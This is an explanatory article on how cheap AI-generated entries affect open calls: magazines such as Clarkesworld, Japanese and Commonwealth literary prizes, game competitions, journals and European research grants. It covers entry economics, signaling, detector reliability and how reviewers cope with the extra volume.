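# Generated submissions in contests, open calls and selection processes

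## How does an open call work, and what changes when entries cost almost nothing to make?

An open call invites anyone eligible to submit an entry, and a selector then chooses among the entries. Open calls are run by magazines that read unsolicited stories, prize organizers, research funders, employers with a vacancy, scientific journals, software projects that pay for reports of security flaws, and shops that give away a phone to attract attention. The selector is whoever reads the entries and chooses among them, such as an editor, judge, recruiter or reviewer. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or code on request, reached the general public at the end of 2022. A generated submission is an entry whose content came wholly or mostly from such a system.

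Most open calls charge no entry fee, but entrants put in effort and selectors spend time reading. The effort required also limits the number of entries, though few organisers planned it that way. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes magazines, newspapers' letters pages and journals as older systems that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit volume. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) makes a related point about journals. Authors consider whether their work stands a chance before they submit it, so part of the selection happens before the selector has seen anything.

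### When is it worth entering?

Write p for the entrant's chance of winning, v for the value of the prize and c for the cost of entering. Someone who weighs these up enters when

p × v > c.

Entering is worthwhile for anyone whose chance of winning is above c/v, the cost of entering divided by the value of the prize. If the prize is worth five times the cost, everyone with a better than 20% chance enters, and if it is worth ten times the cost, everyone with a better than 10% chance does. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, v and c matter only through their ratio, so halving the cost draws in the same extra people as doubling the prize.

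In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words (Willison, 2023, *A Concerning Trend*), so a 5,000-word story earned $600. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of acceptance, an entry of that length is worth 60 cents on average, which is more than it costs to have a chatbot produce the story. A person who spends thirty hours writing one would average two cents an hour. Writers who face those odds and want money stay away, and those who enter anyway either rate their chances much higher or want something else, such as readers or a first publication. The gap is wider for longer work, because a 22,000-word novella is worth only $2.64 at the same odds but takes a human writer months and a chatbot a few more minutes.

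One in a thousand is a pessimistic acceptance rate for an average entry. Chill Subs, a directory of literary magazines, lists *Clarkesworld*'s rate as 0.48% or 0.35%, roughly one story in 200 to 300. The magazine has since raised its pay to 14 cents a word, according to The Grinder, a database of fiction markets. At those rates, a 5,000-word entry earns about $2.50 to $3.40 on average. A generated story should do far worse than that, since *Clarkesworld* forbids them, but it doesn't have to do well to cover its cost.

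People decide whether to enter based on the chance they think they have, and they judge that chance poorly. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which authors, who were specialists judging their own field, gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, when about 25% of papers got in. Neil Clarke, who edits Clarkesworld, traced much of his problem to websites and channels that promote "write for money" schemes, whose followers may have had no idea of the odds. In February 2023, shortly before he temporarily closed the magazine to new stories, 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans. Other editors told him that always-open magazines with high pay rates had a much worse problem than those with short submission windows or low pay. That is roughly the pattern the entry condition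 predicts, although Clarke's own explanation, that the schemes advertise those magazines most, would produce it too.

AI does not remove every burden of entering. A paper under review at one journal usually cannot go to another, so the months of waiting count towards c however fast the author wrote it. A job applicant still has to fill in the form. That may soon change, since AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without supervision, can complete and send the application as well as write it. Geraint Rees of University College London said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero".

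### The selector's hours

The entrant's calculation leaves out the selector's time. Reading a thousand entries at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. If the reader earns $15 an hour, an entry worth 60 cents to the entrant has a screening cost (what a selector spends on one entry before accepting or rejecting it) of $2.50, about four times as much. If the number of entries doubles but the reading hours stay the same, selectors can give each entry only five minutes, or leave half of them unread. Congestion occurs when there are more entries than selectors can examine with care.

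Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out where this leads if writing keeps getting cheaper. In his model of research papers an author writes

n = (b₀ + b × u) / c

papers, where b₀ is what the author gains from merely having written one (a line on a CV), b is the extra gain if somebody uses it, u is the chance of that, and c here measures the cost of writing. Halve the cost and output doubles. Authors whom nobody reads go on writing too, for the sake of b₀. Readers meanwhile have a fixed stock of attention, so the number of papers they can check stays where it was, and the share they check falls towards zero.

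In Kuhle's model, readers ration their attention by reputation, the probability that an author's paper is correct. They ignore authors with poor reputations, trust those with excellent ones and check those in between. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the reader and a wrong one does damage of 2. If the attention needed to check a paper is valued at 0.2, readers check every author between 20% and 90%. If competition for attention raises that value to 0.5, they check only those between 50% and 75%. They now ignore an author at 30% and trust one at 80%, both of whom they would have checked before. The effect reverses if AI reduces the attention needed for checking proportionally faster than it reduces the effort of writing, so the model doesn't prove that outsiders must lose. It also leaves out the glance that selectors actually give the first page. Still, it seems plausible that any hurried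 reader would check fewer authors and rely more on reputation. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes another shortcut with a similar drawback, in which overloaded evaluators of new ideas rely more on rules of thumb that count against novelty.

### Effort as a signal

The effort an entry took also gave organisers information about the entrant. The economist Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) gives the standard account of how this works, starting from an employer who cannot see how good the applicants are. A costly signal is an action that shows quality because weaker candidates find it harder or more expensive to perform. For this to work, the net benefit of sending the signal must differ between types of sender, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*.

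*Hidden Characteristics III* (Mackie-Mason, 2008) explains the idea with two kinds of designer, fast learners and slow ones. To use invented numbers, suppose an employer will pay $80 more to a designer who seems to be fast. Writing a proposal that addresses the employer's problem in detail takes a fast learner one hour, worth $30, and a slow learner four hours, worth $120. The fast learner gains $50 by writing it, while the slow learner would lose $40. Because the $80 lies between the two costs, only fast learners write detailed proposals, and the employer can correctly treat one as the sign of a fast learner, even if the proposal itself is of no use to anyone. If a chatbot can write the proposal for a dollar, both kinds of designer send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

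This filter differs from the one in the entry condition, though generation weakens both. In Spence's model, weak candidates stay out because the same act is more burdensome for them, whereas in Bergstrom and Gross's the burden is the same for everyone and weak entrants stay out because their chances are worse.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that written applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire coders for small jobs, had worked the way Spence described. Before large language models (the systems behind chatbots) spread, employers were willing to pay more for applicants who tailored their proposals to the job, and tailoring predicted who would complete it. Afterwards, that willingness fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion.

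A selector could respond by asking for more. If a two-page proposal has become trivial to produce, requiring twenty pages and a working prototype might restore the old gap between $30 and $120. Achim (2026) studies this response in *The Verification Bottleneck*, using a model of a journal. When work becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, so the editor demands broader projects to keep them apart, and these take reviewers longer to check. Eventually, keeping them apart requires more reviewer time than any finite budget can supply, and the editor has to start treating some strong and weak researchers alike. Achim also cites theoretical work by Cetemen and Ozdenoren in which the signal survives AI but places a heavier burden on the strongest candidates.

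### Three problems that look like one

People who describe a "flood" of AI entries often conflate congestion, the loss of information, and one actor posing as many people, which computer scientists call a sybil attack. Each can occur without the others. A magazine may receive a thousand machine-made stories so clumsy that an editor recognises every one by the end of the first page. Good stories are still as easy to judge as before, but the editor has spent a week on congestion. An employer may get the same twenty applicants as last year, all now with fluent, tailored letters. The employer can easily read twenty letters but learns nothing from them. In a giveaway that draws its winner by lot, nobody has to read the entries, but a person with five hundred accounts has five hundred chances to win.

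The remedies therefore differ. A limit of one entry per person stops people from sending the editor dozens of stories, but it doesn't help the employer. In the giveaway, it works only if the organiser can tell that the five hundred accounts belong to one person.

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, make a similar distinction for journals between congestion and what they call dilution. Congestion slows a journal down. Dilution means that poor papers get through, so the journal's endorsement is worth less to people who write good ones, and they have less reason to submit. In their model, this decline can happen suddenly once the volume of poor submissions passes a threshold, so a journal might look healthy until quite late.

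Bichler and Gopal also divide easily produced papers into those that contain errors or report research nobody performed, and those that are valid but unimportant. Automated checks can catch many of the first kind but not the second, because those papers have no errors to find. In one twelve-week experiment they describe, 936 AI agents produced 936 studies with code and data. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints (papers posted before peer review) on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected ones, barely better than flagging at random.

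The extra entries may therefore be good ones. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, for researchers early in their careers, rose by 142% between 2022 and 2025. Only 5% of them fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Bad entries take up a panel's time, but the panel can reject them. When nearly every entry meets the threshold and funding has not grown, choosing among them starts to look like a lottery.

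### How much of the growth is due to AI?

When entries are easier to make, people have a reason to enter more often. Whether they have done so, and how many of the extra entries would otherwise not exist, are separate questions. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 papers and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that easier production does not by itself establish that it has caused submissions to increase. Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. The fullest example of all four comes from the management journal *Organization Science*, where Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, examined 6,957 first submissions received since January 2021.

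Timing is the easiest evidence to get. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023, a rise about twice the size of the one it saw during the COVID-19 pandemic. The earlier window includes ChatGPT's first year, which if anything makes the rise look smaller. But much else changed over those years, and submissions were already increasing. Lawford notes that leading economics journals saw a substantial rise between 1990 and 2012, before ChatGPT existed. Recent growth does look much faster than the older trend. Achim compares Elsevier's growth in submissions of about 20% in 2025, and Springer Nature's of over 30%, with the 4–6% a year at which scientific publication grew over much of the twentieth century. However, this compares submissions with published papers, which may grow at different rates.

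Detectors, programs that estimate how much of a text a machine wrote, give more direct evidence of the cause. Gartenberg and colleagues ran abstracts through one called Pangram. It classed nearly all of those from before ChatGPT as human, which suggests it was not simply reacting to academic prose. After the launch, submissions with little or no AI text fell, and those with more of it rose by enough to account for both that fall and the whole 42% increase. The editors conclude that AI use, rather than organic growth, is the main reason for the increase. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not quite establish the cause. If a journal went from 100 papers a month to 142, and 60 of the 142 had machine-written abstracts, AI might have made the 42 extra papers possible. But the field might instead have grown by 42 papers, while 60 authors who would have submitted anyway had a chatbot rewrite their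 abstracts. The detector would give the same results in both cases. It also misses AI used for coding or background research.

Editors at *Organization Science*, probably without recognising the writing as AI's, desk-rejected (turned down before expert review) 70% of the submissions that the detector scored above 70% for AI text, compared with 44% of those it scored under 15%. This is consistent with people sending in weaker work when writing takes little effort, but it does not show that AI made the work weaker. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and the editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that much of the gap comes from differences between authors who rely heavily on AI and those who don't. Editors who judge by eye which entries are generated, as Clarke did, catch the clumsy ones but cannot count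 those they miss.

Comparison groups are in principle the strongest of the four. Gartenberg and colleagues took 48 business schools whose output in a list of prestigious journals had jumped after a ranking based on that list appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 that had similar earlier records but no such jump. After ChatGPT, the schools that had chased the ranking increased their submissions more, including submissions with heavy AI text. Leaving out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, where research has grown fastest, gave similar results. Because both groups had ChatGPT, the test shows that pressure to publish affects how people use AI, but not how many papers would have arrived without it. Comparing people who adopted AI with people who did not would provide a group without it, but the keenest producers may well adopt first, so the two groups could differ in output for reasons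 other than AI.

Together, the four make AI the most likely main cause of the rise at *Organization Science*, though nobody can say how much of the 42% would have happened anyway. Few other open calls have published anything as detailed. Rees and his co-author James Wilsdon collected figures from twelve research funders and found that applications had risen by an average of 57% since 2022, but they wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly whether or how" AI is behind the change. A cleaner test would compare two calls run by one organisation over the same years, one for written proposals and one for something a chatbot cannot supply, such as a live audition or a physical prototype, to see whether only the first grew.

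## What has happened to magazines, literary prizes and creative competitions?

*Clarkesworld* has an unusually full record of how generated stories affected it. Its editor, Neil Clarke, also developed its submission software and publishes figures from it, most recently in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026). The magazine has appeared online since October 2006, and Liptak (2026), in *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*, counted 241 issues at its twentieth anniversary. Anyone may submit a story, and Clarke considers it important to keep submissions open because new and little-known writers have few other routes into print.

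### How Clarkesworld came to close

Until late 2022, the cheats Clarke dealt with were plagiarists. There were few of them, and his staff caught them when someone recognised the story, when a tool for disguising copied text left its usual marks, or when other editors passed on a warning. Spam had been growing since the start of the pandemic, according to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories*, but the staff could still handle it with their existing routine.

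Clarke said in Marketplace's *What happens when robots write sci-fi?* (2023) that the staff noticed about 50 stories that seemed machine-written in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, then about twice as many in January and more than 500 by 20 February. These numbers roughly agree with a chart of his bans that he posted on his blog in mid-February. A correspondent quoted in Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) read the chart as showing fewer than 20 bans a month up to October, then 50 in December, about 115 in January and nearly 350 in February so far.

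By around noon on 20 February, the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, Clarke told NPR (*Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories*, carried by WDIY). He expected twice the normal number of submissions by the end of the month. He closed the magazine to new stories that day, "in the spur of the moment", he told Kotaku (2023). Otherwise he would have spent the day chasing spammers instead of handling the real submissions.

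The "write for money" blogs and videos that Clarke blamed gave followers step-by-step instructions and a list of magazines to try. According to Post Alley (2024), many submitters pasted *Clarkesworld*'s guidelines into the chatbot, including the warnings that zombies and sexy vampires are a hard sell. Clarke described the typical result to New York Magazine, in an article that RealClearBooks excerpted as *Drowning in Slop* (2024). In it, the year is 2250 or so, the environment is collapsing, and only three scientists can save the Earth. Each scientist gets a paragraph of description. Then the problem is solved, with no account of how, and everyone celebrates.

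Clarke ranked these stories among the worst he had seen in 17 years and told several interviewers that he had never been in danger of publishing one. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that the senders had "absolutely no hope of selling to us". *Clarkesworld*'s trouble in 2023 was therefore almost entirely the volume of submissions. The novelist Sue Burke (2024), in *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers*, counts some of the scammers among the victims, which seems right for the people at the bottom of the scheme, who had followed instructions that could not earn them anything.

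However, Strange Horizons, which also publishes science fiction, wrote in the week of the closure that it had seen no big spike in chatbot submissions.

Clarke went public partly hoping someone would suggest a remedy, and he explained why he would not use the obvious ones. Detectors, some of which he had tried, were unreliable, and OpenAI's own tool caught only 26% of AI-generated text in the company's tests. A submission fee would have driven away too many legitimate authors. Requiring stories on paper was, he said, not viable for the magazine. He did not say why, but about 40% of its submissions come from outside the United States, and international postage would have acted as a fee for those writers.

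### A second queue

*Clarkesworld* reopened in March 2023 with a new procedure, which Clarke described in May 2025. Authors first declare that they wrote the story without AI tools. An automated check, which Clarke built himself, then splits the stories into two queues. Those that look normal go to the slush readers, who do the first reading of unsolicited work. Suspicious ones go to a queue that only Clarke can see, and he evaluates each one. If he is certain that a machine produced the story or that the author copied it, he bans the sender. If he is only 99% convinced, he rejects the story and flags the author, so that the check will also pick out that person's next submission. If he thinks the check made a mistake, he moves the story back to the main queue and considers whether the check needs adjusting.

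Clarke has not revealed what else the check looks for, and he changes it regularly since spammers adapt. He calls it a pressure valve, because the slush readers can carry on with their normal work while the suspicious stories pile up elsewhere. He doesn't claim that it saves time, but he credits it with getting the magazine through surges significantly worse than the one that closed it. The screening work has moved from the whole team to Clarke, who describes it as a substantial addition to his workload.

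When the check wrongly diverts an honest writer's story, the writer waits between a few hours and a couple of weeks longer for an answer. Clarke has accepted and published some of these stories, and he sees no sign in his data that false positives have affected his final choices. That is reassuring about the stories he rescued, but he would probably never find out if he rejected a human writer's story with 99% certainty that it was generated. He argues that such stories would not have got any further anyway, which may well be true, since only about one submission in 80 reaches the second round.

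In 2024 Post Alley reported that AI had generated about half of the magazine's 1,500 to 2,500 monthly submissions. Clarke counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month, excluding every entry that led to a ban. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024, but the number of stories he found suspicious but could not be sure about rose by about the same amount, so the number he had no doubts about hardly changed. He wrote that none of the suspicious stories had a chance of reaching the second round. In all, 179 stories reached that round, 20 fewer than the year before, though acceptances rose slightly. He attributes the drop to editors doing more of the first reading, because they are pickier than slush readers.

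The generated submissions also changed in 2025. The first waves were wholly generated stories from outside the United States, but by January 2026 Clarke was seeing more and more that were only partly generated, and the United States had become the main source. Because of the time he spends dealing with AI, Clarke has also had to put off short reading periods for stories in other languages. Earlier ones had worked very well, and nobody counts the writers who would have entered the postponed ones.

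The pattern is uneven among other fiction magazines. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* reports 2,800 stories from a single two-week window, and the editor suggests that popularity alone does not explain the number. David Steffen's magazine *Diabolical Plots*, which also takes submissions in windows, received 1,797 stories in July 2025, accepted 25 and disqualified seven. Steffen notes in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* that this was not a record for the magazine. His figures suggest that not every fiction magazine is overwhelmed.

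### Japan's newcomer prizes

The sharpest jump in 2026 came in Japan, where publishers run annual contests to find new novelists. The Hayakawa SF Contest closed its fourteenth round at the end of March with 1,012 entries, compared with about 400 in a normal year. The newspaper *Nikkei* reported the figures in August, and Kim (2026), in *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져* ("Novels written by AI pour in"), relayed them in Korean. Other kinds of fiction saw smaller rises:

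| Prize | Publisher | Entries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hayakawa SF Contest | Hayakawa Shobo | 1,012, against about 400 usually |
| *Kono Mystery ga Sugoi!* (crime fiction) | Takarajimasha | 731, up 60% |
| Dengeki Novel Prize (light novels) | Kadokawa | up 40% |
| Shincho Newcomer Prize | Shinchosha | up 30% |

Nobody has established how many of these entrants used AI. Someone at Hayakawa guessed that at least two or three in ten entries were written with it. Suspect manuscripts tend to start with blank lines between paragraphs, then lose them somewhere in the second half, where the style suddenly turns smooth. This clue will not stay useful for long, since any entrant who hears of it can delete the blank lines.

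Taken at face value, the publisher's guess explains only part of the rise. Two or three in ten of 1,012 entries is between 200 and 300, while the contest grew by about 600. AI would account for a third to a half of the growth if none of those writers would otherwise have entered, and for less if some would have. The true share could be much larger, because the publisher said "at least". Contests for quite different kinds of fiction also grew in the same year, which suggests a common cause, and no candidate is more obvious than AI, but this is still an inference from timing and one insider's estimate.

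Critics, newer writers and editors read the entries in one to three preliminary rounds before well-known authors choose the winner. These preliminary readers handle nearly all of the additional entries, because the final judges see only a shortlist however many people enter. If the number of entries keeps growing, *Nikkei* expects costs to rise by several million yen a year (tens of thousands of dollars), and pessimists there think publishers will drop some of the prizes.

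### Why two game competitions ended

Two video game competitions stopped in November 2026. Headlines blamed a flood of AI games for both, but the organisers gave rather different reasons.

The Australian STEM Video Game Challenge had run for 12 years when it was cancelled. Entry was free, and school students, alone or in teams of up to four, submitted a game on a set theme with a design document and a short trailer. *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop* (Parrish, 2026) describes the contest as overrun. But Cathy Zemaitis of ACER, the educational research organisation that ran it, gave no figures in her statement to PC Gamer for *Educational game dev program cancelled because students were submitting games*. She said generative AI had made it "harder to judge what students made themselves" and had moved the programme away from its original purpose.

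These are separate problems. The first is one of fairness, since judges cannot compare two students' work if they don't know who did it. The design document, which showed how a team had planned its game, might once have helped with this, but a chatbot can write that too. The second problem would remain even if every student admitted using a chatbot. One stated aim of the challenge was to help students develop real-world skills, and a child who asks a chatbot for a finished game skips most of the practice. One parent wrote on Reddit that their son and his friends had met regularly for several years to build their entries. The competition gave them a reason to meet, whether or not they won.

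The Atari Homebrew Awards honour amateur games written for old Atari machines. Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026) explains that the organiser, known as James, considers every game released during the year; the awards take no submissions. On 23 November James, who hosts the online show ZeroPage Homebrew, announced that the ninth edition would not take place. *'I Saw No Path Forward'* (McFerran, 2026) attributes this to a dramatic rise in AI-coded games, which it describes as submissions. Because there were no submissions to close, James could not reduce his workload as Clarke had.

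Volume did play a part. Some developers were releasing several games a week with AI's help, and James said in the statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Flood of new AI games" kills retro homebrew competition* that this flood made him rethink how games qualified. He wanted to reward only people who had coded their own games, and he considered three possible rules:

- Excluding every game with any trace of AI would have shut out talented programmers who had perhaps used it only for a repetitive chore such as entering data.
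- Admitting everything would have set games that AI made in days against games that someone had coded by hand over months, and he expected justified complaints.
- A limit on the amount of AI would have required a way to measure it. No standard for that exists, and some developers would not tell him what they had used even when he asked several times.

James would have faced the same three choices with half as many games, so the number of games seems to have raised the question but not to be the reason he couldn't answer it. He says the great majority of developers now use AI to some degree, which makes the first rule much harsher than it would have been a few years ago. He calls the awards suspended and hopes to bring them back once things settle.

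### Winners under suspicion

A jury may also choose a generated entry without knowing it. *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening* (Li, 2026) describes two such cases in China, both confirmed by the organisers. In July 2026 a calligraphy competition in Dongguan gave second prize to a work with oddly uniform characters and identical punctuation marks. After people online pointed this out, the organisers confirmed that the work was AI-generated and removed it from the list of winners. In the same week the organisers of a photography contest in Hohhot withdrew first prize from a picture of three sanitation workers resting on a bench. Viewers had noticed garbled lettering on the uniforms and awkward hands. An investigation found that the picture was AI-generated and had not been taken at a real place, and the organisers suspended the whole event.

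In both cases members of the public noticed within days what the judges had missed. Judges look briefly at each of many entries to assess its quality, while thousands of people can study a single winner to check whether it is real, so the judges may not have been careless.

Literary cases are harder to settle because a story has no visual errors, such as malformed hands, to reveal that it was generated. In May 2026 the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had drawn 7,806 entries. Readers soon accused Jamir Nazir, the Trinidadian winner for the Caribbean, of having used AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone ran all the winning stories since 2012 through the detector Pangram, which reported at least some AI use in Nazir's story and those of two other writers. *Granta*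 ended its partnership with the prize.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to rely on AI detectors, which it considers inconsistent. It asked the regional winners for drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, concluded that none had used AI, and then named Nazir the overall winner, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Nazir said he wrote six or seven drafts, often by dictating into his phone and polishing each line before starting the next.

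A similar dispute followed in October over the Caine Prize for African Writing. Days after Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won it with "The Blue Fighter", *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram flagged almost the whole story. Kundizeza denied using AI. Investigators for the prize spent a month on interviews, drafts and document timestamps and established that he had worked on the story for a total of 27 hours. He kept the award and its $13,000, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026).

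*The Atlantic* defended its article by saying that Pangram had rated the stories of all 25 previous winners as fully human. This shows that the detector does not routinely flag the kind of fiction the prize rewards, but a detector that wrongly flagged one such story in 20 would still have a 28% chance of clearing all 25. The organisers' evidence could be faked, since a writer could type out a generated story slowly or ask a chatbot for earlier drafts. But to produce a convincing history with 27 hours of timestamps, Kundizeza would have had to start faking it before anyone had accused him. From what the organisers have described, both writers seem more likely to be innocent than not, and neither case belongs on a list of generated winners.

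In France, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt investigated a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien in September and dropped it from their longlist. He too denies using AI. NPR notes that every writer accused in this year's prize disputes was nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, called the pattern racism. Most studies of Pangram have found no tendency to wrongly flag non-native writers, but people still choose whose stories to check with it.

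### From easy to spot to hard to prove

In 2023 Clarke said that nothing generated had come near publication. In October 2026 Lesley Conner, the editor-in-chief of *Apex Magazine*, wrote in *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that *Apex* had published an AI story in its previous issue, although it bans them. Several other publishers and magazines had admitted within a few weeks that one had got past them or nearly had. These editors work in speculative fiction, where people had been warning about such entries for longer than almost anywhere else.

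Part of the difference may be that editors in 2023 missed a few good generated entries among the clumsy ones. The Caine Prize results give a small reason to doubt this, since Pangram found no generated text in any earlier winner. More likely, the entries themselves changed. The models write better now, and if Clarke is right about partly generated stories, more of the people using them also do some of the writing and would fix a jump like the one from the three scientists to the party.

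The small literary magazine *The Martello Journal* described one such case in *We Got Hosed* (2026). On 30 November 2026, anonymous tipsters wrote that one of its contributors, who had recently won many awards, had built much of a writing career on AI. The editors reread the piece they had published and found turns of phrase common in AI writing. They then ran it through two detectors, which flagged it every time, whether it was alone or mixed with human text. The contributor denied the charge but had no notes or drafts to show, and suggested that a grammar checker might be responsible. The editors apologised to readers and said they were very confident, though not certain, that the piece was generated. They did not name the contributor.

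This remains a suspected case. The missing drafts are weaker evidence than they look, because many writers overwrite a single file and, before this year, few had any reason to keep proof of their work. The two detectors' results are not independent evidence either, since the same feature of a writer's style could cause a false positive in both.

The editors were most alarmed that they had enjoyed the piece enough to overlook flaws they might otherwise have caught, because it touched on AI and agreed with their opinions about it. They wondered whether the piece had been generated from their back issues. They also found that their guidelines had never forbidden AI, so they left the piece in place. They have yet to decide whether a rule should cover grammar checkers, research or translation.

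*Apex* already had a rule, but it did not help. Conner wrote that she now feels she must treat every author as a suspect until she has proof that a human wrote the story. For the first time in 15 years as an editor, she has seriously questioned whether the work is worth it.

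## What has happened to grant applications?

Research funders also receive far more applications than they did before ChatGPT, but many of these are good, unlike the stories that led *Clarkesworld* to close submissions. A funder, usually a government agency or charity, invites researchers to propose projects, and panels of other researchers decide which to fund.

Rees and Wilsdon published the broadest figures in *Nature* in April 2026. The twelve funders they cover handle hundreds of thousands of applications, but all are partners of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which Wilsdon directs, so they are not a random sample. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, the 57% rise between 2022 and 2025 began slowly, and applications were up 17% by 2024. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European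 Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

For every 100 applications the funders received in 2022, they received 117 in 2024 and 157 in 2025, so about 70% of the rise came in the last year. Wilsdon argues that AI is probably behind much of the rise because it began soon after ChatGPT's launch. It did begin then, but most of the growth came more than two years later. Perhaps researchers needed time to learn the tools, and the chatbots of 2025 were much better at long documents than the first ones. But in 2025 the United States also cut thousands of research grants and the EU began advertising for foreign scientists, which may have increased applications too.

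The gap between 14% and 142% growth is another reason for caution. Applicants to the British Academy could use the same chatbots as everyone else, so something other than access to AI must explain the difference.

### Records in Europe

The EU's Marie Curie fellowships pay researchers with a doctorate to work in another country. They drew 10,360 proposals in 2024 and 17,066 in 2025 (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals*, 2025). In September 2026 the total reached 21,627, the most for any call in the 40 years of EU research programmes (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026). The original budget for that call covered about 1,600 fellowships, slightly fewer than the year before. At that number, the success rate would fall from nearly 10% to about 7%.

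The European Research Council (ERC) awards Starting Grants of €1.5 million over five years to early-career researchers for projects they devise themselves. The latest call closed on 14 October 2026 with 7,710 proposals, 60.4% more than the year before, and the ERC expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The success rate is falling partly because the budget is smaller. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the ERC will award 373 grants, down from 421. With the previous year's 4,807 applicants, that cut alone would have lowered the success rate from 8.8% to 7.8%. The additional applicants lower it further, to 4.8%.

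In a letter quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Painful measures’ to limit resubmissions needed, says ERC head*, ERC president Maria Leptin wrote that the council's 91 review panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each. Some panels now have more than 250. The ERC has added members, but a panel that grows too large stops functioning as a group, and each panel meets for only a week at a time. If a panel spent forty hours of that week on discussion, it could spend 24 minutes on each of 100 proposals, but less than ten minutes on each of 250. The ERC has since stopped requiring panels to discuss every project in depth. Before the 60% jump, reviewers told Science|Business, a research policy news service, that they felt the strain but were not yet at breaking point.

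### Why good proposals are harder to rank than bad ones

Some of the fall in substandard Marie Curie proposals, from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, may have come before ChatGPT, which was released four years after the comparison starts. Still, the panels now see an unusual surplus of excellent proposals. The Commission gave certificates to 9,847 applicants from the 2025 call whose proposals were excellent but for whom it had no money, according to ERA Portal Austria's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026). It expected to fund about 1,650 others, or one in seven of the excellent proposals. Together, the two groups make up about two-thirds of all proposals.

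A reviewer can reject a hopeless proposal as soon as they find one fatal flaw, but they have to read a good one to the end and then compare it with every other good proposal near the cut-off. Reviewers are not very consistent at this. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Jerrim and de Vries of 4,000 social science proposals, in which different reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

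A simple model shows why similar proposals make this worse. Suppose a reviewer's score equals the proposal's true quality plus a random error. The correlation between two reviewers is then

r = Q / (Q + E),

where Q is the variance of quality across the proposals (a measure of how far apart they are) and E is the variance of the reviewers' errors. A correlation of 0.2 means that E is four times Q. A panel would need to average four reviewers' scores before quality accounted for half of the variation in the averages.

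If AI helps the weaker applicants most, so that the proposals lie only half as far apart in quality, Q falls to a quarter of its old value, because variance scales with the square of the spread. The correlation drops to about 0.06, and the panel needs sixteen reviewers to do what four did before. Many terrible proposals would instead widen the spread in quality, and reviewers would agree more.

Nobody has measured how far AI has narrowed the spread, and some disagreement between reviewers reflects different views of what science is worth doing rather than error. But the model matches what Rees calls "quality compression". According to Times Higher Education, he told a League of European Research Universities webinar that good writing for everyone raises the quality floor but not the ceiling, which makes excellent ideas harder to tell from adequate ones.

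### Other reasons for the growth

Christina Egelund, Denmark's minister for higher education and science, blames AI. She told Science|Business that her country's public research foundations are "being run over with possibly AI-generated applications". But several other things changed at the European funders in the same years, and one of them probably explains most of the largest recent jump in applications.

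The ERC had changed who could apply for the Starting Grants call that grew by 60%. Researchers used to be eligible between two and seven years after their doctorate. They can now apply from the day they receive it until ten years afterwards, according to BayFOR's *ERC Work Programme 2027*. This doubles the eligible period from five years to ten, so if people in the newly eligible years had applied as often as the others, applications would have doubled even without AI. They presumably apply less often, since new graduates have little to show a panel and people eight or nine years past their doctorate could already apply for a Consolidator Grant, the ERC's award for mid-career researchers.

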